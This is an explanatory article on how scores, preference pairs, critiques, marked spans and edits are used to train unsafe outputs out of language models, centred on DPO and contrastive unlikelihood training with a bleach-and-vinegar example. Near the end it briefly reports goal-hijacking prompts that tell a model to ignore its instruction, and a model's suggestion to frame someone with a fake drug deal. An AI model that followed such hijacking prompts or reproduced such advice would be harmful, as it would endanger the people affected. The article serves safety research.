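# What makes preference and critique data suitable for correcting unsafe model outputs

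## Forms of feedback and what correcting a model requires

A language model is a program that continues text. Its developers first pretrain it on a very large body of writing, which enables it to produce fluent answers, including harmful ones, on almost any subject. They then correct it with feedback on its answers from people, or from other models standing in for them. Further training uses this feedback to adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. The feedback may be a score, a choice between two answers, a written comment, a highlighted phrase or a rewritten answer. These forms give very different information about what went wrong, and the training methods that use them have different requirements.

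### Tokens, probabilities and two losses

A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary, given all the text so far, and the next token comes from that distribution. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, write this as

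$$p_\theta(x) = \prod_t p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, $x_{<t}$ is everything before it and $\theta$ stands for the parameters.

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples. Like all such training, it works by reducing a loss, a number that is large when the model does badly. In likelihood training, the loss for each token of an example text is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model assigned to that token. The loss is about 0.11 for a token with probability 0.9 and about 4.6 for one with probability 0.01, so training mostly raises the probability of tokens to which the model assigned low probability. Pretraining uses this loss, as does supervised fine-tuning, where the texts are examples of good answers.

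Unlikelihood training instead lowers the probability of selected tokens. The loss for each one is $-\log(1-p)$, which is about 2.3 when the model gives the token a probability of 0.9 and close to zero when it gives it 0.01. Welleck and colleagues devised the method to reduce repetition, not harm. When their standard model always took the most probable next token, on average 43% of the short word sequences in its continuations were repeats, compared with 0.5% in human text. A program can list the tokens to penalise for repetition without human help, because they have already appeared in the text, but it cannot identify harmful tokens this way.

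The unlikelihood term also does not specify which tokens should become more likely in place of the penalised one. Probabilities at each step sum to one, so any probability the penalised token loses goes to other tokens. Welleck and colleagues therefore paired the unlikelihood term with a likelihood term on the correct next token.

Penalising every token in a bad answer, rather than only those at fault, can cause trouble because most of the words in a bad answer are good ones. *Reasons to Reject?* (Xu, Cai and colleagues, 2023) introduces contrastive unlikelihood training (CUT), which uses written criticism to find the tokens at fault. When CUT skipped this step and penalised every token, training failed to converge. The experiments covered general instruction-following and summarization, but the reason to expect trouble isn't specific to those tasks.

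### One dangerous answer

Suppose a user asks for a stronger household cleaner and the model answers "mix bleach with vinegar and open a window". Mixing bleach with vinegar, or with any other acid, produces chlorine gas, which causes coughing, breathing problems and eye irritation, according to the Georgia Department of Public Health's *Dangerous Household Cleaning Combinations*. Futurism's *ChatGPT Tells User to Mix Bleach and Vinegar* describes a similar case, in which a Reddit user asked how to clean some bins and ChatGPT gave a recipe with half a cup of vinegar and, optionally, "a few glugs of bleach".

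Most of the answer is fine. Bleach is an ordinary cleaner, ventilation is good advice, and "mix bleach with" could have continued safely with "water". The problem is "vinegar" (treated here as one token), and only because of what precedes it. The same token would be correct in a salad dressing recipe. Correcting the model therefore means lowering the probability of "vinegar" given this request and the words "mix bleach with", not its probability in general. An inappropriate token here is one that a method identifies as part of a fault in a particular response.

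Feedback on the answer could reveal that something is wrong, where it is, why it is wrong, and what should replace it.

| Form of feedback | Applied to the bleach answer | That | Where | Why | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 2 out of 10 | Yes | No | No | No |
| Preference pair | Rejected: the bleach answer. Chosen: "scrub it with hot water and dish soap" | Only relative to the other answer | Only by comparing the texts | No | A different answer |
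| Positive judgment | "Clear, brief and practical." | No | No | No | No |
| Critique | "Bleach and vinegar react and release chlorine gas, which is dangerous even with a window open. Dilute the bleach with water instead." | Yes | In words | Yes | If the writer offers one |
| Marked span | "vinegar", highlighted | Yes | Yes | Only with a label or note | No |
| Corrected version | "mix bleach with water and open a window" | By implication | By comparing the texts | No | Yes |

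### Scores and preference pairs

A score of 2 shows roughly how bad an answer is but not what is wrong with it, since a rude answer and a useless one might both earn a 2. *STRIDE* (2026), a paper on feedback for step-by-step reasoning, gives an example using the equation 2x + 5 = 13. One wrong step moves the 5 across with the wrong sign, another jumps to x = 3 with no working, and both receive 0.2. The problem is worse for long responses. *HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) points out that when a response runs to thousands of words, a low mark for factual correctness may not show where the mistakes are.

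Scores are also hard to give well. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that people calibrate them poorly and find them more effort than comparisons. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) generated legal work at three deliberately different quality levels and had practising attorneys evaluate it both by pairwise comparison and by scoring against a checklist. The comparisons recovered the intended order with a mean rank correlation of 0.908, compared with 0.150 for the checklist scores, and took less than half the time. The study concerns the quality of legal drafting, not harm, but it helps to explain why comparisons are so popular.

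A preference pair consists of two responses to one prompt, with a label marking the better one as chosen and the worse one as rejected. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, describe this label as a single bit of information per response. It doesn't show how much worse the rejected response is, so a response that could injure someone gets the same label as one that is slightly wordy. CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, observe that the better response is rarely better in every respect. If a response recommending dish soap is chosen over one that mentions vinegar, bleach and a window, the label doesn't show which of those three made the second response worse.

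### The DPO loss

The older way to use such pairs, reinforcement learning from human feedback, first trains a separate reward model to predict which answers people prefer and then trains the language model to earn high predicted rewards. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, removed the separate model. Their method, DPO, trains on the pairs directly with the loss

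$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)]\big)\Big], \qquad \Delta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

- $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the chosen response and $y_l$ the rejected one (winner and loser).
- $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability it gives to the whole response $y$.
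- $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, normally a frozen copy from before DPO began.
- $\beta$ is a positive number that sets how strongly the loss holds the model near the reference.
- $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.
- $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all pairs in the dataset.

$\Delta(y)$ measures how far training has raised or lowered a response's probability compared with the reference model. At the start, the two models are identical, so both values of $\Delta$ are zero and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. If training then doubles the probability of the chosen response and halves that of the rejected one, with $\beta = 0.1$, the loss falls to about 0.63. Each update raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, with larger updates for pairs the model currently ranks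 in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could cause the model to degenerate.

The formula doesn't single out "vinegar". The log-probability of a response is the sum over its tokens, so with the dish-soap answer as the chosen one, DPO pushes down "open a window" along with everything else. If the chosen answer is instead "mix bleach with water and open a window", the opening "mix bleach with" contributes the same amount to $\Delta(y_w)$ and $\Delta(y_l)$ and cancels, so the first remaining difference is "water" against "vinegar". (The words after it don't cancel, since they follow different text.) A pair can therefore indicate where the error is, but only through the choice of the two texts, not through the label. However, CH-Wang and colleagues saw DPO training break down on pairs that differed by one small edit, and settled on a variant of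 the DPO loss for them.

### Written judgments

A judgment is a written evaluation of one response. A positive judgment only approves, while a critique names faults. "Clear, brief and practical" is a positive judgment, and it accurately describes even the bleach answer.

A conscientious rater could easily write it. Gharpure, Hunter and colleagues (2020), in *Knowledge and Practices Regarding Safe Household Cleaning and Disinfection for COVID-19 Prevention*, surveyed 502 American adults, and only 35% identified the rule against mixing bleach with vinegar. Yet 82% agreed, strongly or somewhat, that they knew how to clean their homes safely. From such a rater the method gets no sign of a fault, and possibly an instruction to produce more answers of the same kind. Even accurate praise is of little use for repair. Wang and colleagues collected written feedback on responses and then human edits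 based on it, and when they trained a model to make such edits they dropped all feedback that began by calling the response "perfectly helpful", because it suggested no improvement. (They had filtered out unsafe prompts beforehand, so their data is about helpfulness.)

A critique can cover all four columns of the table. Song and colleagues note that written feedback can localize an error, name a violated constraint, and suggest a fix, but not every critique does so. "This is dangerous" is also a critique, and it adds little to a score of 2. Even the full critique in the table mentions vinegar without being linked to any token in the response, so the training method has to make that connection.

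Another problem is that users normally see the first answer and have no critique to offer. On reasoning puzzles, mathematics and creative writing, Song and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning over several turns made models better at revising after feedback but barely improved their first attempts. In the bleach example, such a model would withdraw the recipe when a user objected but still give it to the next user.

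### Marked spans and corrected versions

A marked span shows directly where the problem is. The clearest evidence that location helps concerns a kind of harm, toxicity, but comes from GPT-2, an old and small model. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, trained it to write less toxic continuations of prompts that tend to provoke toxicity. One run received a single reward from an automatic toxicity scorer for the whole text. The other used the same scorer after every sentence and rewarded each sentence according to how much it changed the toxicity. Average worst-case toxicity was 0.192 before training, 0.130 with the single reward and 0.081 with the sentence-by-sentence reward. The second run differed only in using the scorer to locate the toxicity, which required more queries.

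Human markings are less consistent. Wu and colleagues also had people mark errors in long answers to factual questions. The annotators agreed poorly on the exact boundaries of errors but reasonably well on whether a given sentence contained a factual error. In the bleach answer, one person might mark "vinegar" and another "mix bleach with vinegar". Both are defensible, but unlikelihood training on the second would also discourage "mix", and with it the safe advice to mix bleach with water. Omissions are even harder to mark, because a missing warning has no words to highlight. Wu and colleagues let annotators apply the label for incomplete information only to whole outputs.

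Harm can also be spread across several words in a response. *Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) examined how fine-tuning data erodes a model's safety and found that the harmful signals were concentrated in the first tokens of responses but also scattered through the rest.

Marking the good and bad parts of an answer adds little time, at least for people who are already reading carefully. In the study by CH-Wang and colleagues, annotators took 419 seconds to compare two long answers and 455 seconds, 9% more, to compare them and also mark what they liked and disliked, with reasons. The model then rewrote the disliked spans one at a time, and the versions before and after each rewrite became a preference pair. Human judges gave the model trained on these pairs an Elo score (a rating from head-to-head contests) of 1634, against 1465 for a model trained on ordinary preference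 pairs. The 95% interval for that gap ran from 4 to 247 points, so its size is quite uncertain, and the study measured general quality, not safety.

A corrected version supplies the replacement for the mistake. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) describes fine-tuning on the corrected text, or pairing it with the original as the chosen and rejected responses in preference training. Fine-tuning maximizes the likelihood of the corrected text alone, so the probability of the mistaken word, "vinegar", falls only because the probability of its replacement, "water", rises. Preference training also includes the mistake in the loss, as part of the rejected response.

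Corrections mostly repeat the original response, which can also mislead training. Wang and colleagues found that their editing model often returned the original response unchanged. They suspect this happens because the loss adds up over tokens and human edits leave most tokens unchanged, especially early ones, so copying already gives a low loss. Corrections also take more effort than other feedback and depend on the evaluator's skill. For example, two thirds of the people in the cleaning survey might have seen nothing to correct.

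*Bridging the Gap* (2023) notes that simpler feedback formats are generally easier to collect and train on but contain less information. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) orders training methods by how much of that information they keep, from whole critiques, through scores for individual steps, to preference pairs. But richer feedback only helps if the method can use the extra information. The DPO loss has no term for why a response is wrong, and the unlikelihood term needs the location of an error but cannot use a replacement for it. Feedback can show that a response is wrong, where, why, and what should replace the error, and correction methods differ in which of these they depend on.

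## How a critique is used to find and penalise faulty tokens

Contrastive unlikelihood training (CUT) identifies the tokens a critique refers to by running the model over the same answer twice, once with the critique in the prompt and once with invented praise, and comparing the tokens' probabilities. Xu and colleagues designed it after reviewing three older ways of training on written judgments, which they thought each left much of a critique's content unused.

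### Three earlier methods

Forward prediction trains the model to write a response and then the judgment of that response. For a request $x$, a response $y$ of $N$ tokens and a judgment $j$ of $Q$ tokens, the loss is

$$L_f = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x) \;-\; \frac{1}{Q}\sum_t \log p(j_t \mid j_{<t}, y, x)$$

Learning to criticise the bleach answer may not have the intended effect of stopping the model from giving it, because the response comes before the judgment. The first sum is ordinary likelihood training on the response, so it raises the probability of "vinegar" even when the judgment is negative.

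In imitation learning from language feedback (ILF), the model receives the request, the response and the critique, and writes an improved response. This rewrite is then used either as the only target of likelihood training or as the chosen response in a DPO pair, with the original as the rejected response. The critique influences training only through the rewrite. If the model can't act on a critique such as "dilute the bleach with water instead", the rewrite will be no better than the original, but the model will still be trained on it.

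Hindsight puts the judgment in the prompt and trains the model to produce the response that earned it:

$$L_h = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x, j)$$

The argument for this method is that the model learns bad responses only together with negative critiques, so a developer can later request good responses. *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024) applies the idea to toxicity. Each training example carries one of five tags, from "very toxic" to "nontoxic", and after training the model (GPT-2 large) always receives the "nontoxic" tag. Xu and colleagues worry that likelihood training still uses the bad responses as targets, which increases the risk that the model will produce them.

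### One answer under two judgments

CUT borrows the hindsight prompt to measure how a judgment changes the likelihood of each token in a response. The prompt contains a request and a judgment, and the task is to write a response that fits the judgment, whether or not the response is good. If the judgment is that bleach and vinegar release chlorine gas, a fitting response is one that mixes them. A true critique therefore makes the faulty token, here "vinegar", more likely. This is easy to get backwards, because a user who sends such a critique in a conversation wants the model to drop the vinegar.

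The method sorts its training data into three types. The table shows them with the bleach example.

| Type | Response | Judgment in the prompt | Good answer to the request? | Fits the judgment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Align-P | "mix bleach with water and open a window" | "Perfect!" | Yes | Yes |
| Align-N | "mix bleach with vinegar and open a window" | "Bleach and vinegar react and release chlorine gas..." | No | Yes |
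| Misalign | "mix bleach with vinegar and open a window" | "Perfect!" (fake) | No | No |

CUT makes each Misalign example from an Align-N example by replacing the critique with stock praise, which avoids having to collect Misalign examples separately. The response stays exactly the same, so any change in a token's probability comes from the judgment.

Xu and colleagues illustrate this with a trivial fault. The request is to identify a certain retired linebacker, the response is "a former American football player", and the critique is "Not capitalized." The model gives "a" a probability of 0.82 when the prompt contains this critique, but 0.03 when it contains "Perfect!" instead. The probability of "former" is 0.94 with either prompt. The probability of "player" is low in both cases, at 0.02 with the critique and 0.03 with the praise, but this doesn't indicate a fault because only the difference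 between the two probabilities counts.

### The detection rule

Write $j^-$ for the critique and $j^+$ for the fake praise. The set $U$ of inappropriate tokens is

$$U = \{\, t \;\mid\; p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x, j^-) - \lambda \cdot p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x, j^+) > 0 \,\}$$

where $\lambda$ is a number of at least 1, fixed before training. Put another way, CUT flags a token when the critique makes it more than $\lambda$ times as likely as the praise does.

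Suppose "vinegar" has a probability of 0.60 under the critique and 0.30 under the fake praise, and $\lambda$ is 1.1. (All the probabilities for the bleach answer are invented.) Then 0.60 − 1.1 × 0.30 = 0.27, which is above zero, so CUT flags it. If "window" has a probability of 0.50 under both, the result is 0.50 − 1.1 × 0.50 = −0.05, so CUT does not flag it.

The capitalization example also shows why $\lambda$ should be a little above 1. The marker that ends the response has a probability of 0.89 under the critique and 0.85 under the praise. Nothing is wrong with ending there, but the difference of 0.04 would flag the marker with $\lambda = 1$, though not with $\lambda = 1.1$. A higher value means fewer false alarms but more missed faults. In the first version of the paper, Xu and colleagues chose among 1.1, 1.2 and 1.5, and their released code uses 1.2 for the main experiment.

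The rule can flag tokens that are not at fault. The critique of the bleach answer contains the words "bleach", "window" and "vinegar", but its only objection is to combining bleach with vinegar. A model that tended to repeat words from its prompt would raise the probability of all three, and the rule would flag them all. Detection therefore depends on how well the model interprets the critique. Xu and colleagues rely on in-context learning, the ability of language models to use information in a prompt without further training, and that ability varies a great deal between models.

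### The loss

CUT lowers the probability of flagged tokens and raises that of the others. The first part of its loss is

$$L_1 = -\frac{1}{N}\Big(\sum_{t \notin U} \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x) + \sum_{t \in U} \alpha\, p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x, j^-)^{\gamma} \log\big(1 - p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)\big)\Big)$$

The probabilities inside the logarithms are computed with no judgment in the prompt, because users will prompt the model without one. The number $\alpha$ sets the overall strength of the penalty. The factor $p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x, j^-)^{\gamma}$, which Xu and colleagues added in the later version of the paper, makes the penalty larger for tokens that are more probable under the critique, and $\gamma$ controls how much larger.

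If the ordinary probability of "vinegar" is 0.40, and $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ are both 1, the penalty is −0.60 × ln(1 − 0.40) = −0.60 × ln(0.60), or about 0.31, before averaging over the tokens of the response. The weight of 0.60 equals 1 − 0.40 only by coincidence. Without the weight, the penalty would be about 0.51.

The weight measures how well a token fits the critique, not how much damage it could do. With $\gamma = 1$, the missing capital letter in the example from Xu and colleagues would get a weight of 0.82, higher than the 0.60 for the word that turns a cleaning tip into a recipe for chlorine gas. A critique could include a risk of injury, but the loss has no separate term for severity.

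A more important consequence for safety is that CUT trains the model to make every unflagged token more likely, so if detection misses "vinegar", training reinforces the word it should have suppressed. When only one word in an answer is bad, this risk is limited to one position. The method is much less suited to a response that is harmful throughout, such as a working plan for a burglary. The critique would have to raise the probability of nearly all the harmful steps for CUT to flag them, and training would reinforce any it missed.

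The second part of the loss compares Align-P with Align-N:

$$L_2 = -\frac{\mathbb{1}(x \to y)}{N}\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x) \;-\; \frac{1 - \mathbb{1}(x \to y)}{N}\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, j, x)$$

Here $\mathbb{1}(x \to y)$ is 1 if the response is a good answer to the request and 0 if it isn't. The model is trained to maximise the likelihood of good responses given the request alone. For bad responses, the critique is added to the prompt, which gives the hindsight loss. The total loss is $L_{\text{CUT}} = L_1 + L_2$.

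For the bleach answer, $L_2$ raises the probability of "vinegar" when the critique is present, and $L_1$ lowers it when the critique is absent. Together they train the model to distinguish the two situations. They probably also help detection, since they widen the gap in probability that the detection rule uses.

The critique suggests "water" as the replacement, but neither part uses it as a target. The right replacement therefore has to come from what the model has already learned or from good responses elsewhere in the data.

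### Results on general faults

For their main experiment, Xu and colleagues used 1,317 examples from Shepherd, a dataset of written judgments of responses to tasks such as math word problems and commonsense reasoning. They call the experiment offline because the responses didn't come from the models being trained. They trained two 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 models, the pretrained model and the chat model, which Meta had already trained to follow instructions.

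In AlpacaEval, GPT-4 compares the model's answers to 805 instructions with those of DaVinci003, an older OpenAI model, and the score is the percentage of comparisons the model wins. TruthfulQA contains questions that can lead a model to repeat common human falsehoods, and the score is the percentage of questions on which the model ranks a true answer highest.

| Method | Llama 2: AlpacaEval | Llama 2: TruthfulQA | Llama 2 Chat: AlpacaEval | Llama 2 Chat: TruthfulQA |
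|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 1.87 | 36.28 | 81.09 | 45.44 |
| Forward prediction | 7.11 | 34.28 | 33.21 | 37.69 |
| Hindsight | 10.22 | 35.61 | 36.67 | 39.01 |
| ILF with likelihood training | 4.01 | 37.03 | 79.31 | 45.65 |
| ILF with DPO | 3.11 | 41.84 | 83.22 | 51.51 |
| CUT | 61.06 | 49.33 | 90.73 | 52.58 |

The score rose from 1.87 to 61.06 after training on only 1,317 answers, and the answers alone don't explain most of that gain. A plain pretrained model scores badly on AlpacaEval partly because it hasn't been taught to answer instructions, so training on any answers might raise its score. But in the first version of the paper, Xu and colleagues also trained the plain model on the same responses without the judgments, and it reached only 7.56.

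The same baseline lowered the chat model's score from 81.09 to 27.24, and the older methods, forward prediction and hindsight, lowered it nearly as much. This happened because all three raise the probability of flawed responses, and the chat model's own answers were mostly better than the ones it was learning to copy. The judgments reduced the loss only slightly.

ILF did poorly with the plain model, which Xu and colleagues attribute to that model's inability to write good revisions. With the chat model, ILF with DPO came within about one point of CUT on TruthfulQA but was 7.5 points behind on AlpacaEval. So a model that can already revise well gets much of CUT's benefit from a simpler method, and nearly all current models can revise better than Llama 2 Chat could.

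CUT made these gains without a loss of knowledge. The plain model's scores on three standard tests of science questions, commonsense and general knowledge rose by 0.05 to 1.12 points.

CUT's lead over forward prediction is much smaller on summarization. Xu and colleagues trained on 10,827 summaries with human judgments and measured word overlap with reference summaries. The plain model scored 10.87, compared with 38.51 after forward prediction and 39.89 after CUT. With thousands of examples of one narrow task, even training a model to copy imperfect responses produces most of the improvement in score.

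The gains also shrink as the starting model gets better. On AlpacaEval, CUT added 15.5 points to the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat, 9.6 to the 13-billion one and 0.3 to the 70-billion one, partly because the largest model already won 92.7% of its comparisons and had little room to improve. But the gains also shrank on TruthfulQA, from 7.7 to 7.1 to 2.4 points, where scores were not near the ceiling. Llama 3 8B, the newest model in the study, improved by only 0.3 points on AlpacaEval and 0.2 on TruthfulQA. The Shepherd critiques may have described mistakes that the better models no longer made. All of these models date from 2023 and 2024 and are far weaker than current ones, so the gains on Llama 2 are a poor guide to how much CUT would improve a model today.

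### Removing parts of the method

Xu and colleagues then ran an ablation study of CUT on the chat model. The table gives TruthfulQA scores after training on Shepherd and word-overlap scores after training on the summaries.

| Version | TruthfulQA | Summarization |
|---|---|---|
| Chat model before training | 45.44 | 23.44 |
| Full CUT | 52.58 | 40.12 |
| Without $L_1$ | 39.01 | 37.46 |
| Without the good responses in $L_2$ | not applicable | 26.37 |
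| Without the criticised responses in $L_2$ | 47.24 | 33.92 |
| Without the weight on the penalty | 48.84 | 40.05 |
| Penalty on every token of a bad response | failed to converge | failed to converge |

Removing $L_1$ removes both the detection and the penalty, and the TruthfulQA score falls to 39.01, below that of the untrained chat model. This equals the hindsight score in the earlier table because the Shepherd training set contained no good responses with positive judgments (Align-P examples), which leaves CUT with only the hindsight loss. The whole gain on TruthfulQA therefore depends on adding the penalty to hindsight, and CUT achieved it without any Align-P examples.

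Summarization does need the good responses. Without them, the score drops to 26.37, not much above where the model started. Xu and colleagues suggest that a model needs positive examples to adapt to a specific task. It makes sense that a model can't learn a format from a penalty, since a penalty only lowers the probability of what the model already generates.

The weight on the penalty was worth 3.7 points on TruthfulQA and almost nothing on summarization.

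The last row matters most for anyone choosing feedback data, because if penalising whole bad responses worked, a simple "bad" label would be enough and the critique would be unnecessary. Xu and colleagues report the failure without explaining it, but the mathematics of the penalty offers a likely reason. A model computes a raw score for each token in the vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities. *Structural Automata for Neural Semantic Parsing* (2026), which uses unlikelihood training to keep a model from breaking the rules of a formal language, proves that the total push of the penalty on those scores is $2m$, where $m$ is the probability being penalised.

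The penalty thus falls hardest on the words the model is most confident in. If the model gives "a" in "open a window" a probability of 0.95, the push against it is 1.9, while the push against "vinegar", at 0.40, is 0.8. Penalising every token would hit a harmless article more than twice as hard as the dangerous ingredient, and would do the same to every predictable word in every bad response. Most of those words are grammatical, and a model that learns to avoid them loses the ability to write sentences, which would plausibly keep training from stabilising.

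The ablation doesn't show that a critique is needed to locate the fault. Spans marked by people would also identify the tokens to penalise, but Xu and colleagues didn't compare CUT with training on such spans. They also didn't report how often the flagged tokens matched the ones a person would have picked. The evidence for the detection rule is the models' improvement and a few examples.

### Evidence about harm

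Xu and colleagues use "inappropriate" for errors of any kind, even a missing capital letter. CUT may well reduce harmful answers, since its detection rule does not depend on the type of error, but their experiments don't test this because they include no harm benchmark. The closest is TruthfulQA, and a model can avoid popular misconceptions and still explain how to hurt someone.

No later work seems to test CUT itself on harmful requests either. Follow-up work applies the idea to other problems. *Natural Language Fine-Tuning* (2024) compares token probabilities under different prompts to train step-by-step reasoning, and *FaGeL* (2024) builds on CUT for embodied agents, which act in a physical environment.

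*TIS-DPO* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to a safety test of the detection rule. It starts from preference pairs instead of critiques, and compares two models to decide how much each token should count in the DPO loss. One model, $\pi^+$, leans towards good responses and the other, $\pi^-$, towards bad ones. Let $r$ be the probability that $\pi^+$ gives a token, divided by the probability that $\pi^-$ gives it. The token's weight is $k\,r^{\mu}$, where $k$ and $\mu$ are constants and $r$ has an upper and a lower limit, so that no single token counts for too much. For rejected responses $\mu$ is negative, so tokens that are more likely under $\pi^-$ than under $\pi^+$ get more weight. If $\pi^+$ gives "vinegar" 0.30 and $\pi^-$ gives it 0.60, then with $k = 1$ and $\mu = -1$ its weight is 2, while "window" at 0.50 under both has a weight of 1. CUT compares the same ratio, inverted,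 with $\lambda$ to make a yes-or-no decision, and then trains the model to make "window" more likely, whereas the weighted DPO loss still pushes "window" down, with half the weight of "vinegar".

The method beat its baselines on harmlessness and helpfulness using two datasets of human preferences, PKU-RLHF and Anthropic-HH, which is good evidence that comparing probabilities can pick out tokens that matter for harm. But Liu and colleagues tried three ways to obtain the two models, and training them in opposite directions with DPO worked better than using a single model with two different prompts, the approach most like CUT. Prompting worked better on text written by language models than on other text, which is mildly encouraging for CUT because its critiques are usually of model responses.

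In *Gaining Wisdom from Setbacks*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested critiques directly on harmful outputs, using a method closer to forward prediction. They prompted Alpaca-7B, which had no safety training, to give harmful answers to dangerous requests, told it that the answers might be harmful, and had it explain why. Then they fine-tuned it to write those explanations when shown the request and the answer, mixing in ordinary examples of helpful and harmless responses. Unlike forward prediction as Xu and colleagues define it, this method puts the harmful answer in the prompt, so the model gets no likelihood training on that answer.

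On 1,523 requests designed to elicit harmful responses, the share of responses that GPT-4, with human checks, judged harmless rose from 52.5% to 72.4%. Fine-tuning on the good responses alone reached 63.0%. A version of ILF, in which the model revises its answer after a critique, reached at most 62.6%, and a method related to hindsight reached at most 65.7%. One sample from the hindsight-trained model shows the kind of leak that Xu and colleagues feared. Asked how to plant drugs on someone, the model first refused because planting drugs is illegal, then suggested setting the person up with a fake drug deal.

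These results are evidence against the view that learning to write critiques does little for the responses. However, the method of Chen and colleagues also adds a reminder to the prompt at test time, asking for harmless and ethical answers, which may account for some of the improvement over the original model. ChatGLM-6B had already had safety training and had much less room to improve, with its share of harmless responses rising from 95.3% to 96.1%. Its resistance to "goal hijacking", where a prompt tells the model to ignore its original instruction and produce something harmful, rose from 68.4% to 85.3%, compared with 82.4% for the hindsight method. There were only 136 such prompts, so the gap between the two methods is about four responses.

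Chen and colleagues also repeated the Alpaca experiment with critiques that the model wrote without being told that the answers might be harmful, and kept the rest of the procedure the same. The share of harmless responses was 63.3%, almost exactly the same as after fine-tuning without critiques.

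## Praise and fault-finding compared as training signals

A training method can use a critique only if the judge looked for faults in the response. Xu and colleagues encountered this problem while comparing written judgments with scores. They used *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023), a dataset in which four models, drawn from a pool of 17, answered each of 63,967 instructions. GPT-4 then scored and commented on every response. Since the scores and comments cover the same responses, DPO can train on the scores and CUT on the comments.

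### The same responses, judged twice

CUT did poorly with the original comments. Xu and colleagues thought this was because the comments tended to praise a response's strengths. They had GPT-4 judge the same responses again, telling it to reply "perfect" if it found nothing wrong and otherwise to say exactly what was wrong. They collected data for up to 3,000 instructions with four responses each, and ran the main comparison on 1,000 instructions, or 4,000 judged responses.

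CUT did better with the new judgments than with the originals on all five tasks: AlpacaEval, TruthfulQA and the three tests of science, commonsense and general knowledge. It also beat DPO on AlpacaEval, by reported margins of 37.54 and 23.04 points.

CUT's margins over DPO are weaker evidence about feedback than the comparison between old and new judgments, in which the method and the responses stayed the same. The margins come from comparing two whole methods, and CUT includes likelihood training on most of each response, which DPO lacks. GPT-4 also wrote the new judgments to suit CUT, while DPO used general-purpose scores.

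Neither comparison measured harm. Cui and colleagues didn't deliberately include safety conversations in UltraFeedback, and they warn that models trained on it may still produce toxic or unethical text when prompted adversarially.

### Why praise leaves the fault in place

CUT flags a token when the real judgment makes it noticeably more likely than fake praise does. If the real judgment is also praise, the two prompts are nearly the same, so there is little to detect.

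Suppose the judgment of the bleach answer is "clear, brief and practical". The probability of "vinegar" might be 0.31 under this judgment and 0.30 under the fake judgment "Perfect!" (these numbers are also invented). With $\lambda = 1.1$, the detection rule gives 0.31 − 1.1 × 0.30 = −0.02, so CUT does not flag the word. Under the critique about chlorine gas, the probability of "vinegar" was 0.60 and the rule gave 0.27.

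The first part of CUT's loss then reinforces "vinegar". For a token with probability $p$, likelihood training applies a total push of $2(1-p)$ to the model's raw scores. That is 1.2 for "vinegar" at 0.40, but only 0.1 for a predictable word at 0.95. The training therefore acts most strongly on words to which the model gave lower probabilities, including the dangerous ingredient in this answer.

The second part of the loss doesn't lower the probability of "vinegar". If the praised response counts as a good answer in the dataset, CUT trains on "vinegar" again with only the request in the prompt. If it counts as a criticised answer, CUT trains on "vinegar" with the praise in the prompt.

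A few such examples can do a lot of damage. When CUT misses the fault, the first part of the loss raises the raw score of "vinegar" by $1-p$, or 0.60. When CUT catches it, the penalty lowers that score by $p$, or 0.40, multiplied by the weight of 0.60 from the critique, which makes 0.24. At these probabilities, one praised copy of the bleach answer cancels two and a half criticised copies. (The balance reverses for a word that the model already strongly favours, since likelihood training has little left to add.)

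Praise in a judgment does not by itself harm CUT, which fails when the judgment omits the fault. "Clear and practical, but vinegar makes bleach release chlorine gas" still identifies the fault, so it should raise the probability of "vinegar" about as much as the critique alone would.

### What else changed with the new judgments

This explanation follows closely from the detection rule, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of praise versus criticism, because the new judgments also differed in wording and format.

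The format of GPT-4's new comments could have helped on its own. When a response has no faults, GPT-4 replies "perfect", which is almost identical to the "Perfect!" that CUT inserts as fake praise. With the original comments, CUT compared a passage of commentary with a single word, so some of the differences in token probability could have come from length and style. Those differences might produce both false alarms and missed faults, regardless of the commentary's content.

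UltraFeedback's comments may also not be full of praise. Cui and colleagues asked GPT-4 to act as a teacher, describe each answer's weaknesses and suggest improvements. They told it that polite phrases were not required, and they did not ask for strengths in this critique prompt.

But the dataset also contains separate text with praise for many responses. GPT-4 rated each response from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and wrote a short rationale for each rating. In one example, about the best time to take vitamin D, two of the four responses received a 5 for instruction-following, and their rationales contain only approval. Xu and colleagues don't specify whether they used the critiques or the rationales, though their description fits the rationales better.

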